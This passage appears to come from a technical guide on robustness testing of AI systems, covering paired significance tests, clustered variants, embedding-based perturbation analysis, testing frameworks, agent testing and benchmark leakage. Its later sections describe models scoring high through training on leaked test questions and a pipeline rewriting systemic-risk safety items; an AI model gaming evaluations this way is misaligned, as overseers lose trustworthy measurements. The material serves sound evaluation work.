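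The server can also affect results. Kaplan's readings of the same unmodified model varied by up to about three points between server instances, and providers sometimes update a model without changing its name. If a tester runs the clean inputs on Monday and the perturbed ones on Friday, any difference may come from a change in the service. Alternating clean and perturbed inputs in one session is safer.

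The temperature setting controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. At zero, the model always takes the most likely token. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against using this setting to remove random variation, because it also changes the behavior being measured. The exception is when the aim is to study the model at that temperature. For example, if a model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and one across a set of true-or-false questions, its average accuracy at normal temperature is 67%. At zero, it correctly answers every question where that probability exceeds one half, so its accuracy rises to 75%.

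### The system's own variation

Kaplan put every question to each of 40 model configurations twice. Nothing changed between the two samples, so any difference was noise. On the questions about self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about three percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, a range that should miss the true value only 5% of the time, excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, which is the number expected by chance. If a tester's reruns produce "significant" differences in many more than 5% of cases, something is wrong with the analysis or the system is changing during the test.

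Averaging several answers to each question reduces the noise, but with diminishing returns. In an example from Miller, the probability of a right answer is spread evenly from zero to one across the questions. With K answers per question, the variance of the average score, relative to a single answer, is

(1 + 2/K) / 3

Sampling two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance by a third, and sampling four reduces it by half. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

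Repeats are more useful when the tester compares two scores on the same questions, since much of the variation in difficulty then cancels. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, worked out how large a difference between two typical models must be to count as significant on HumanEval, which has only 164 problems:

| Method | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Treat the two sets of scores as unrelated | 11 points |
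| Compare the scores problem by problem | 8 points |
| Compare problem by problem and average repeated answers | 2–4 points |

These figures are for pairs of models, but the same reasoning applies to clean and perturbed inputs given to one model.

The right number of repeats depends on how much the system's outputs vary between runs. In another case from the AI Verify Foundation's pilot, the testing firm Fairly AI examined software that scores job candidates' interview answers. The firm found it hard to determine the number of runs in advance, so it scored the answers several times and used the results to work out the minimum number needed.

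Repeated runs also can't show how the system would do on other questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, separates benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Repeated runs are enough if a bank cares only about 100 particular questions, but if those questions stand for everything its customers might ask, the error bars must also allow for the choice of questions.

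### Testing the pairs

Suppose a tester runs 100 questions with and without typing errors, and later runs 1,000 questions with the same proportions:

| | 100 pairs | 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 82 | 820 |
| Right when clean, wrong when misspelt | 8 | 80 |
| Wrong when clean, right when misspelt | 3 | 30 |
| Wrong both times | 7 | 70 |
| Drop in accuracy | 5 points | 5 points |
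| p-value | 0.23 | 0.000002 |

The p-values come from the exact McNemar test, which uses only the pairs whose grade changed. If typing errors neither help nor harm, each changed grade is as likely to be a repair as a break, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 in 11 tosses:

p = 2 × [C(11,0) + C(11,1) + C(11,2) + C(11,3)] / 2¹¹ = 2 × 232 / 2048 ≈ 0.23

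A harmless perturbation would produce a split this uneven almost one time in four, so the tester can't distinguish the five-point drop from chance. With 80 breaks and 30 repairs, the same drop would almost never occur by chance.

The 89 pairs with unchanged grades don't affect the p-value. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the test with 20 problems, on which a new method fixes eight wrong answers and breaks one correct answer. That gives a p-value of about 0.04, below the usual threshold of 0.05, even though the sample is a fifth as large.

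A p-value of 0.23 doesn't show that the system is robust either. The standard error of the drop in the smaller test is

√[(0.11 − 0.05²) / 100] ≈ 0.033

where 0.11 is the share of changed grades and 0.05 is the drop. The 90% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 10.4 points to a gain of 0.4. Kaplan reports such results with an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains this interval. Here it is about ±10 points. A tester who needs to rule out a loss of more than five points has not done so.

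#### Tests without labels

A tester without labels can use the system's own variation as a baseline by running each clean question twice and the misspelt version once. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, only the misspelt version's answer differs from the first clean answer in 60 cases, and only the second clean answer differs from it in 35. If typing errors had no effect, the two kinds of change would be equally likely, so the same coin-toss calculation applies. It gives a p-value of about 0.01, which shows that typing errors change the answers more often than a rerun does.

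### How many pairs to run

The tester can estimate the number of pairs before running the full suite. For a test at the 5% level that has an 80% chance of detecting a real drop δ, when a share d of the grades changes, the approximate number is

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

With d = 0.11 and δ = 0.05, N is about 340. Detecting a two-point drop (δ = 0.02) with the same share of changed grades would require an N of about 2,150. A small trial run can give a rough estimate of d.

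In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) applied the same calculation to 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard. The benchmarks were too small to reliably detect any gap of two points or less, but large enough to detect every gap above five. Standard sample-size calculators assume two separate groups of questions, and Kotawala warns that some give half the required number if the user simply adjusts the result for the correlation between the two scores.

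Ordinary typing can realistically lower accuracy by about two points. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, the six models lost between 0.63 and 1.79 points at the higher perturbation strength, averaged over 3,360 items with keyboard errors, missing accents or missing apostrophes. Only two losses were significant after correction for multiple tests. Qwen3-14B's loss of 1.31 points was one of them, but Gemma 3 4B's slightly larger loss of 1.34 points was not. A larger loss can fail to reach significance when more grades change in both directions, because those changes make the net loss harder to distinguish from noise.

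Judge models add noise. When Kaplan had the same judge score the same replies twice, the judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability, so more questions would have improved precision much more than a better judge. That measurement leaves out the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt, which Messing (2026) included in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. In applications to safety and political ideology, standard errors that ignored these choices were 53% to 70% too small. More questions don't remove this error. A judge's bias cancels out if it is the same for clean and perturbed answers, but testers can't assume that, so it is worth rescoring a sample with another judge and another prompt.

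### Small slices and zero failures

Slices often contain only a few dozen questions, and few of their grades change. Five changed grades can't reach the 5% level even if all five are breaks, since the p-value is 2/2⁵, or 0.0625. Six breaks and no repairs give 0.031. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) illustrates this limit. It compared AI judges with human listeners on altered recordings, with at most eight recordings for each of 48 combinations of fault and scoring criterion. Only two combinations showed a significant difference on the exact test, and in both, the humans caught the fault in all eight recordings and the AI judge caught it in none.

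Error bars also become unreliable. The usual formula for a 95% interval around an accuracy p̂ on N questions is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √[p̂(1 − p̂) / N]

If the system answers all 25 questions in a slice correctly, p̂ is 1 and the interval has zero width, as though the tester had proved that the system never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests with known true accuracies. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, which common statistics software can compute, or a simple Bayesian interval. For 25 right answers out of 25, the Wilson interval runs from 87% to 100%.

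The same problem arises when a whole suite finds no failures. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent tests is (1 − r)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when r is about 1%, so 300 tests with no failures are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1%. For N tests, the upper limit is roughly 3/N. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 independent tests with no failures.

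### Many tests at once

A suite with 75 tests at the 5% level will produce about four false alarms on average even if no perturbation has any effect:

75 × 0.05 = 3.75

The average stays the same when scenarios share outputs, but the false alarms then tend to arrive together.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 75 tests, each p-value must be at or below 0.05/75, or about 0.00067, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. Holm's method gives the same protection and sometimes detects more effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/75, the next with 0.05/74 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold.

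The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/75, the second smallest with 2 × 0.05/75 and the kth smallest with k × 0.05/75. The tester finds the largest k for which the p-value is at or below its threshold, then reports the tests with the k smallest p-values. Under the method's assumptions, at most 5% of the reported effects will be false alarms on average. This suits a team that wants leads to investigate, but Holm's method is better if a single failed test would block a release.

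After correction for multiple tests, small slices can rarely show a significant effect. To reach the corrected threshold of 0.00067, a slice needs at least 12 changed grades, even if all of them go in the same direction. That is nearly half of a 25-question slice. Larger samples are affected too. Detecting a five-point drop takes about 775 pairs when correcting for 75 tests, compared with 340 without correction.

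It is easier to run fewer tests, which a tester can do by naming a handful of main comparisons in advance and treating the rest as exploration. Picking out the most striking results afterwards makes any correction invalid, so the Python library *evalci* (2026) applies Holm's or Benjamini and Hochberg's method to every pairwise comparison between models, not just the ones a user wants to report.

Kaplan's study shows how to follow up an exploratory result. A preliminary run on seven aspects of behaviour found a drop of about 18 points in one of them. Kaplan wrote new questions for that aspect and measured again, and the drop was 12 points. Some shrinkage is normal, because an effect that stands out among several is usually partly due to chance.

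### Variants of the same question

The 1,000 pairs in the earlier table are strong evidence only if they come from 1,000 separate questions. A tester might instead make ten misspelt versions of each of 100 questions. If the system reacts the same way to all ten versions of each question, the larger test is just the smaller one copied ten times, and the correct p-value is again 0.23.

Most cases lie between these extremes. Statisticians call the versions of one question a cluster and measure how alike their results are with the intra-cluster correlation, or ICC. It is 1 if all versions of a question give the same result and 0 if they are no more alike than versions of different questions. With m versions per question, the tester divides the number of pairs by the design effect:

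design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

With ten versions and an ICC of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. The 1,000 pairs then provide about as much information as 180 independent pairs, and the p-value rises from 0.000002 to about 0.04.

The correction can be large. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller analysed results from Anthropic's models, treating every question as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, while clustering the questions by passage gave 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages, clustering nearly doubled the standard error.

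Kotawala found an extreme case on MMLU-Pro, a test of about 12,000 questions in 14 subjects. Two neighbouring models on the leaderboard were 6.6 points apart. A tester who treated the questions as independent would calculate that 432 were enough to detect that gap. But the gap came mainly from a few subjects, and treating each subject as a cluster raised the required number to 13,621, more than the test contains. This estimate is rough because there are only 14 subjects.

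The simplest way to handle clusters is to reduce each source question to one number. The tester averages the clean scores over all repeats, averages the perturbed scores over all versions and repeats, and subtracts one from the other:

dᵢ = average clean score on question i − average perturbed score on question i

The average of the dᵢ is the estimated drop, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n, where n is the number of source questions. Repeated answers to the same wording are averaged into their source question's dᵢ, since they aren't independent either.

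Another option is to resample the source questions. The computer draws questions at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original set, then calculates the drop using all versions of each question drawn. After thousands of rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Kaplan did this with 30 questions in six wordings each, and *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* resampled whole groups of inputs that came from the same source.

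With few clusters, these intervals can be too narrow. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that represented the clusters gave intervals of the right width at every sample size. The simulated data followed that model's assumptions, which favoured it. When the researchers changed the assumptions, the model still generally did no worse than the standard formula. In a suite, 300 source questions with one typing error each are usually more useful than 30 questions with ten versions each.

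### Distribution-based perturbation analysis

The tests so far need a grade for each answer or a rule for deciding whether two answers differ, and free text may have neither. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) presents a method for this case called distribution-based perturbation analysis. It tests whether one perturbation of one prompt shifts the answers by more than their usual variation.

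#### The four steps

The tester sends the original prompt k times to get answers y₁ to yₖ, and the perturbed prompt k times to get answers y′₁ to y′ₖ.

*Similarities.* Software computes the cosine similarity s for pairs of answers, using vectors from an embedding model. The results form two sets:

P₀ = all s(yᵢ, yⱼ) with i < j

P₁ = all s(yᵢ, y′ⱼ)

P₀ contains the similarities between pairs of answers to the original prompt, and P₁ contains the similarities between those answers and the answers to the perturbed prompt. With k = 20 answers per prompt, P₀ has 190 similarities and P₁ has 400.

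*Distance.* The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how different the two sets are:

JSD(P₀, P₁) = ½ KL(P₀ ‖ M) + ½ KL(P₁ ‖ M)

Here M is the average of the two distributions, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The result, which serves as the effect size, is zero if P₀ and P₁ have the same distribution and grows as they separate.

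*Permutation.* If the perturbation has no effect, it makes no difference which prompt an answer came from. The computer therefore pools the 2k answers, deals them at random into two groups of k, and calculates the distance again. It does this B times. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the real one) / (1 + B)

If 19 of 999 shuffles reach the real distance, p is 20/1,000, or 0.02.

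The computer has to shuffle the answers, not the similarities, because similarities that share an answer are correlated. Shuffling needs no new calls to the system, but collecting the answers does. For 100 questions in five versions each, k = 20 means 10,000 calls instead of 500, or about $180 at the price per sample in Unique's pilot. Very small values of k don't work. With k = 3, the six answers can be split into two labelled groups of three in only 20 ways, so the exact p-value can't fall below 0.05.

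#### What the p-value leaves open

A large p-value means that the method found no shift in meaning with that embedding model and number of samples. The two sets of answers may still differ in ways the embedding barely captures, such as a missing "not". A small p-value means that the answers changed, possibly for the better.

A small p-value also does not mean that the change is important. The method tests only whether the perturbation has any effect, and almost any edit will slightly change a language model's output probabilities. With enough samples, even a trivial shift in meaning becomes statistically significant, so a tester also has to look at the effect size.

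#### The persona experiments

Rauba and colleagues put instructions such as "Act as a doctor" in front of a healthcare question. They expected four medical roles to leave the answers unchanged and four other roles (comedian, robot from the future, child and reviewer for a machine learning conference) to change them. These are the numbers of roles with a significant effect at the 5% level for five of the nine models:

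| Model | Medical roles | Other roles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

They conclude that smaller models are less robust. Gemma's results fit this, but Llama 3.1 8B did as well as GPT-3.5. The results are also not corrected for multiple comparisons. With a Bonferroni correction for the eight roles, two of GPT-3.5's three significant effects would no longer be significant.

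The results also depended on prompt length. Five of the eight roles had a significant effect in prompts of 200 tokens, and none did at 800 or 900. The role may have less influence in a long prompt, or the method may be less able to detect its influence.

A further experiment combined invariance and directional tests by asking the models for advice on heart disease for invented patients. Some perturbations, such as a new name, should not have affected the advice, while others, such as a cholesterol level that put the patient in a different risk group, should have. Which model did best depended on how many false reactions the tester would accept. Phi-3 did best at a limit of 1% and Mistral 7B at 5%.

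#### Sensitivity to the measuring tools

Rauba and colleagues repeated the persona experiment with other distance measures and embedding models. None of the four medical roles had a significant effect when measured with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but all four did with the energy distance. The results also depended on the embedding model, as no medical role was significant with OpenAI's ada-002 and all four were with each of three alternatives. In their summary, they describe the significance decisions as consistent across distance measures, but these results contradict that. The comedian and the child did produce the largest shifts with all three alternative embeddings, so the ranking of strong effects is more reliable than the decision about whether weak ones are significant.

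In a later version of the method, described in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025), the same group replaces one token of a prompt at a time with similar ones and uses the energy distance to measure how far the answers shift. In one of their examples, legal advice depended on the person's name, which should have been irrelevant.

A tester can depend less on the measuring tools by comparing a perturbation's effect with that of harmless changes. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) uses a set of semantically irrelevant changes to the query as its baseline, instead of the unchanged query. In a suite, the tester first measures how far a set of harmless, human-checked paraphrases moves the answers. A typing error then counts as harmful only if it moves the answers further than those paraphrases do and a reader confirms that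 the new answers are worse.

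## Reusing scenarios on other systems

Choosing and checking the parts of a test takes a lot of work, so a tester who has done it for one system will want to reuse the same scenarios on the next. QuantPi presents this reuse as an advantage of PiCrystal. When two systems share a signature, the same perturber can produce altered inputs that both accept, and the same metric can be applied to both systems' outputs, though the same score may mean different things for each system.

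Software that checks signatures automatically also can't check what values mean. MAITE, a set of Python standards from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lets separately written test components work together. Before a run, a type checker confirms that the components fit, but it can check only the names and types of functions and data. For example, in the image classification standard, a model returns one number per class, which can be a probability or a logit, a raw score with no upper or lower limit (MAITE, 2025).

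Suppose a tester adds the Brier score, (1 − p)², as a metric, and two models pass the type check. The first gives the right class a probability of 0.9 and scores 0.01, which is very good. The second returns a logit of 4 for the right class and scores (1 − 4)² = 9, which looks terrible even if the model is just as confident.

### One typo test, two assistants

Consider two assistants that take a text question and return a text answer. One helps bank advisers find shares, as Unique's does, and the other answers patients' questions about their medicines. A tester runs the same scenario on both and finds that typing errors turn a right answer into a wrong one in 2% of questions. If 15% of real questions contain a typing error, and the bank's assistant gets 500 questions a day while the patients' assistant gets 20,000, the daily numbers of extra wrong answers are:

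bank: 500 × 0.15 × 0.02 = 1.5

patients: 20,000 × 0.15 × 0.02 = 60

The bank's adviser knows the products and reads each answer before the client sees anything, so the adviser will catch some of the system's errors. Most patients have nobody to check the answer, which may be about a dose. A 2% failure rate might therefore be acceptable for the bank but far too high for the patients.

The right answers differ too. If an adviser types "Nestel", the assistant should answer as though they had typed "Nestlé". If a patient types "Losix", the medicine could be Losec, which reduces stomach acid, or Lasix, which removes excess fluid. The best response is to ask which one the patient means, but an invariance test would count that as a failure. The tester has to change the relation for such questions or stop the perturber from altering medicine names.

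The tester also reuses QuantPi's similarity threshold of 0.4. To find out what it means, the tester has experts mark a sample of answers from each assistant as right or wrong, then compares every answer with its reference answer. The similarities might look like this:

| Assistant | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bank advisers | 0.45–0.80 | 0.10–0.35 |
| Patients | 0.70–0.95 | 0.60–0.90 |

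A threshold of 0.4 separates right answers from wrong ones for the bank, because a wrong answer usually describes a different company. For the patients, a wrong answer names the same medicine and symptoms as the right one and may differ only in a number or the word "not". All of the patients' answers therefore pass at 0.4, and no other threshold would separate right from wrong well either.

*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?*, a 2026 guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, suggests two ways to set a limit when no general standard exists. Testers can name failures that are unacceptable however rarely they occur, such as a wrong dose, and require the developer to fix and retest every case they find. Or they can compare the system with an earlier version, with people doing the same work, or with similar systems in the same field. The earlier version is usually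 the easiest comparison because the users and the right answers are mostly the same.

### How other frameworks make parts interchangeable

#### HELM

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) introduced HELM, a benchmark suite from Stanford University. Each run needs a scenario, a model, a way of adapting the task to that model, and one or more metrics. In HELM, "scenario" means a task with its data, so a HELM scenario corresponds to the dataset on which PiCrystal runs its own scenarios.

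HELM's *Code Structure*, a page that its maintainers mark as possibly outdated, describes the interfaces. A scenario's get_instances function returns questions with reference answers. A perturbation's perturb function takes a text and returns an altered text. An adapter turns each question into a request, which is a complete prompt with settings such as temperature. A metric takes the record of the request and the reply and returns statistics. HELM's *Run Entries* shows that a user can reuse a test by writing one line. For example, "med_qa:model=text" runs a set of medical questions on every text model that the software can find.

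HELM applies one perturbation to each question, so combining several means writing a new perturber that contains them. HELM's *Perturbations* describes the standard mix, which shortens phrases such as "she is" to "she's", lowercases the text, inserts common misspellings and varies the spaces between words. It also gives an example of the synonym perturber turning "This was a good movie, would watch again" into "This was a dependable movie, would determine again". Perturbers from an established framework therefore need the same meaning check as new ones.

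#### Robustness Gym

*Robustness Gym* (Goel, Rajani and colleagues, 2021) treats sorting and altering inputs as the same kind of operation. Its "slice builder" takes a dataset and returns slices and a table of zeros and ones recording which items belong to which slice. A slice can contain a dataset's short questions, misspelt copies of all its questions, inputs altered by an attack, or an existing test set. The tester collects the slices in a "test bench" for one task, such as sentiment analysis, and the task determines the metrics. In a three-hour session with the team behind Salesforce's commercial sentiment model, Goel and colleagues tested 172 slices and found performance up to 18% worse on 12 of them.

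A slice can change its meaning on a new dataset. Sample code in Robustness Gym's documentation sorts texts by length into three slices: up to 4 tokens, 8 to 12 tokens, and the longest fifth of the dataset. The first two cover the same lengths on any dataset, but the longest fifth might begin at 30 tokens for customers' questions and at 3,000 for contracts. A tester who compares "long" inputs across those two datasets would be comparing texts of very different lengths.

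#### NRTK with MAITE

For vision models, NRTK supplies perturbers and MAITE connects them to models, data and metrics. NRTK also used to run the model and score the results, but the *v0.27.0* release notes list the removal of both functions. NRTK now has only two interfaces. One takes an image and any bounding boxes and returns both after the perturbation, and the other produces the series of perturbers needed to plot a curve of scores.

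NRTK's *MAITE Interoperability* describes wrappers that turn these perturbers into MAITE "augmentations", which take and return inputs, labels and additional information about each item. Because the labels pass through the augmentation, a perturber that rotates an image can correct the rectangles in the labels to match. It can also record the exact angle. MAITE's evaluate function takes a model, a dataset, a metric and, optionally, an augmentation.

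| Part | HELM | Robustness Gym | NRTK with MAITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | questions with reference answers | table of examples | inputs, labels and item information |
| Sorting | a category stored with each question | dataset in, slices out | no separate part |
| Altering | text in, text out | dataset in, slices out | image and rectangles in and out |
| Reaching the system | adapter builds a request | model passed to the test bench | batch of inputs in, predictions out |
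| Scoring | record of request and reply in, statistics out | metrics set by the task | predictions and labels in, named values out |

A perturber written for one framework won't run in another without extra code, even when both frameworks alter text. NRTK needs a wrapper to work with MAITE, although their developers designed the two to work together.

### What to hold fixed in a comparison

A bank choosing a language model for its assistant should change only the model and keep the same document search, prompts and filters. If it is choosing between two finished products, it should test each one with its own prompts and filters, since it will buy them as part of the product. In both cases, the bank must use the same test.

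#### Perturber version and seed

According to NRTK's release notes, version 0.27.0 changed the default for random perturbers from a fixed seed of 1 to no seed. After updating, a tester who had never set a seed would have got different noise on each run instead of the same noise. The release also fixed an error that turned a strength setting of 0.5 into 0. If a perturber does nothing at zero strength, this error would have made the tested system seem robust because it received unaltered images.

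A seed may not be enough to reproduce the same perturbations. If the perturber takes its random numbers from one continuous sequence, leaving out one image changes the noise in all the later ones. NRTK has added an option that restarts the sequence after every call, so each image gets the same random numbers. HELM avoids the problem by combining the seed with the question's identifier, as its *Schemas* shows. The safest method is to save the altered inputs and send the same files to both systems.

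#### Adapter and prompt template

The adapter adds instructions and worked examples to the question and sets the maximum length of the reply. HELM also records whether it shortened a prompt to fit the model's limit. This matters because misspelt words usually break into more tokens, so a long prompt that fits when clean may lose text when misspelt. The loss in accuracy would then come from the missing text, and could affect one model but not another with a higher limit.

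The tester also has to decide which parts of the prompt to perturb. The sample configuration on HELM's documentation page perturbs only the test questions and leaves the worked examples and reference answers unchanged. A team that also misspells the instructions and examples is running a different test, even with the same perturber.

#### Output parsing

*Concepts & Architecture*, from the documentation of another benchmark framework, LM Evaluation Harness, describes filters that process replies before scoring. One extracts the answer by searching for a pattern, and another takes a majority vote over several replies. The choice of filter can change how robust a system seems. Suppose typing errors reduce the chance of a right answer from 95% to 90% on every question, and the replies are independent. With one reply per question, accuracy falls by five points. With a majority vote over three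 replies, it falls by about two points, from 99.3% to 97.2%. A tester should use a majority vote only if the finished product will do the same.

#### Tools and filters around the model

Singapore AISI advises testers to access a system the way its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory of earlier sessions. A filter that blocks suspicious text might reject a misspelt question before the model receives it. If only one of two assistants has such a filter, a difference in their scores may come from the filter rather than the models. Unique and QuantPi did not resolve this issue in their pilot. The subjects the AI Verify Foundation lists for later tests include the effects of adding a guardrail or rules that depend on the user's location.

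All these settings belong in the record of the test. HELM stores the time of every request because a provider may change the model behind its interface. It also stores which server deployment handled the request, since several can offer the same model. MAITE has no standard way yet to record how a user assembled a test, so users have to keep their own records.

### Why agents strain the idea of a signature

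A signature covers only inputs and outputs, but what an agent does also depends on its state, which includes earlier messages, files and the contents of any accounts it can use. Its actions then change that state:

(yₜ, sₜ₊₁) = f(xₜ, sₜ)

At step t, the agent receives the input xₜ in state sₜ, returns the output yₜ and leaves behind the new state sₜ₊₁.

A tester has to restore the original state before each run so that earlier runs don't affect the result. Suppose a tester asks a shop's agent for a refund, and the agent pays it. If the tester then sends a misspelt version of the same request without restoring the state, the agent finds that it has already paid and correctly refuses to pay again. The tester would record a flip that the typing error didn't cause. Singapore AISI also recommends isolating the test environment from live systems, so that a test can't pay out real money, and faithfully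 reproducing the replies of external tools.

In a conversation, a typing error in the first message can change the agent's reply, and the user's prepared second message may then make no sense. A language model can play the user instead, but then the user's messages also vary between runs. Unique and QuantPi also postponed the question of whether the assistant still works properly after ten messages.

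Testing agents requires additional metrics. If an agent must follow a fixed procedure, the tester can check whether it used the right tools in the right order. If an agent can reach its goal in several ways, Singapore AISI recommends checking the result, such as whether the agent updated a file correctly, regardless of which tool it used. It also recommends checking that the agent did what it claims to have done.

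Because tools may fail or return garbled data, a tester has to perturb their replies as well as the user's messages. A fuller signature for an agent would therefore be

(task, starting state, tools) → (final state, record of actions)

By this definition, two agents with different tools don't share a signature, even if both exchange text with their users. A metric that uses only the final state can still score both agents if their final states have the same format, but a metric that compares their tool calls can't.

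### Wear from reuse

A suite becomes less useful once developers can train on it, and a public perturber lets them generate as many altered examples as they like. Training on these examples isn't necessarily cheating. Kitware's project page, *Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK)*, recommends the toolkit for improving models as well as evaluating them. If training on typing errors makes a system better at handling all typing errors, users benefit.

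The score becomes misleading when the system improves only on the perturber in the suite. To detect this, a tester can keep a second perturber private for each kind of change. Suppose the public and private typo perturbers each reduce accuracy by six points before an update. After the update, the public one reduces it by one point and the private one by five. The system has mostly learned to handle the public perturber's typos, and users will see little of the improvement.

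Published questions can also leak into training data along with their answers. Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, tested an extreme case by deliberately training very small models on the public test questions of HELM-lite, a version of HELM with ten tasks. They trained each model on nine tasks and tested it on the tenth as well. One model had only 69 million parameters, or weights. It beat the best model on the May 2025 leaderboard in all nine tasks it had trained on. These are four of the nine, plus OpenBookQA, a set of science questions it had not seen:

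| Task | Leaderboard's best model | Small model trained on the test questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 80.9% | 88.5% |
| MedQA, medical exam questions | 86.3% | 86.5% |
| GSM8K | 95.6% | 98.0% |
| MATH, competition problems | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| OpenBookQA, not in training | 97.2% | 0.0% |

OpenBookQA is multiple choice, so a score of zero is worse than guessing. The model probably failed to produce answers in the expected form, so the score may not measure how much science it knew. Accidental leakage will have a smaller effect than in this experiment, because Hasan and colleagues showed their models the same questions dozens of times. The experiment shows that a model can score high on public questions with almost no general ability, but not how much leakage has raised the scores of ordinary models.

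HELM keeps a list of models that have trained on each of its datasets, but this works only if the developers know and disclose what was in the training data. Hasan and colleagues recommend supplementing public benchmarks with private questions or questions that change. But a tester who sends private questions to a hosted model also gives them to its provider, so they may not stay private.

### A pipeline that rewrites public questions

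Another defence against leakage is to perturb the published questions before using them. A pipeline from September 2026 does this for systemic risks, which the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate. The accompanying Code of Practice prioritises four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control.

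Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, took 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks and sorted them into these four categories. Their organization, EuroSafeAI, is not an EU body, and a good score doesn't certify that a model complies with the law. They tested 18 models in three stages:

1. The model receives each item as published. The result serves only as a baseline and doesn't count towards the final score, because the model may have seen the item in training.
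2. The pipeline perturbs the item in four ways. It paraphrases the text, switches between formal and casual language, puts the request into a frame such as "How would one do the following?", or asks the model to reconsider its first answer.
3. The pipeline places the request in an invented work setting with instructions, documents and earlier messages.

A language model, Hermes 4 70B, wrote the paraphrases, the changes of tone and the work settings. These are the scores for five of the models, on a scale where 100 is safest:

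| Model | As published | Perturbed | In a work setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.8 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.9 | 79.3 | 88.1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 81.2 | 80.3 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72.1 | 69.0 | 51.5 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 47.7 | 51.1 | 38.5 |

If the models had learned to refuse only the exact published requests, their scores should have fallen sharply in the second stage. The average across all 18 models fell by just 0.4 points, and four models scored slightly higher. This suggests that the models weren't relying much on the exact wording, but the test is weak. Two of the four perturbations only add a frame around the published text or a follow-up question after it, so a model that recognizes the original item will still recognize it.

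The work settings had much larger effects, in both directions. They change so much at once that the scores can't show how much of the difference comes from leakage. A long set of instructions and documents could make a model more or less cautious even with a request it had never seen.

Rewriting also changed what some items tested. One person compared 96 rewritten items with their originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm. For manipulation items, the figure was 67%. It was only half for paraphrases and half for changes of tone, though there were just eight pairs of each. Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge that manipulation items are hard to rewrite without changing what they test. The audit didn't cover the added frames or the request to reconsider.

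These errors matter most for the pipeline's worst-case score, which counts only the model's lowest result on each item. The audit approved 81% of the paraphrases, 81% of the changes of tone and 88% of the work settings. If errors occur independently, the chance that all three versions of an item are valid is

0.81 × 0.81 × 0.88 ≈ 0.58

About four in ten items would then have at least one faulty version that could determine the score. The worst-case scores were 15 to 37 points below the averages, and faulty versions may explain part of that gap.

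A model that has learned the answer to a leaked factual question can still give it when the question is paraphrased. Emmerson and colleagues have published their code and data, so the rewritten items can leak too. Anyone who reruns the pipeline on later models should generate new versions and check a sample of them again.

### When to run the suite again

A system can change even if its name and signature stay the same. CORDIS lists changes that can invalidate earlier test results. The following table pairs each change with a reasonable minimum response.

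| What changed | What to run |
|---|---|
| Model | all scenarios, including repeated clean runs, because the new model's answers may vary more or less |
| Prompt | all scenarios that use the prompt |
| Retrieval index or source data | tests of the document search, then of the whole assistant, after updating the reference answers |
| Tools | all scenarios that use the tools, and a sample of the others |
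| Users' questions | the annotators on recent questions, then new tests for any category that has grown |
| The system's usual outputs | a sample of earlier scenarios, to find the cause |
| Laws or internal policies | the metrics on stored outputs, with new limits or reference answers |

The last row needs no new calls to the system unless the developers also change the prompt or filters to comply with the new policy. For a new retrieval index, testers have to update the reference answers first. Otherwise, an assistant that correctly gives the new fee from a fund's updated fact sheet would fail a test whose reference answer is still the old fee.

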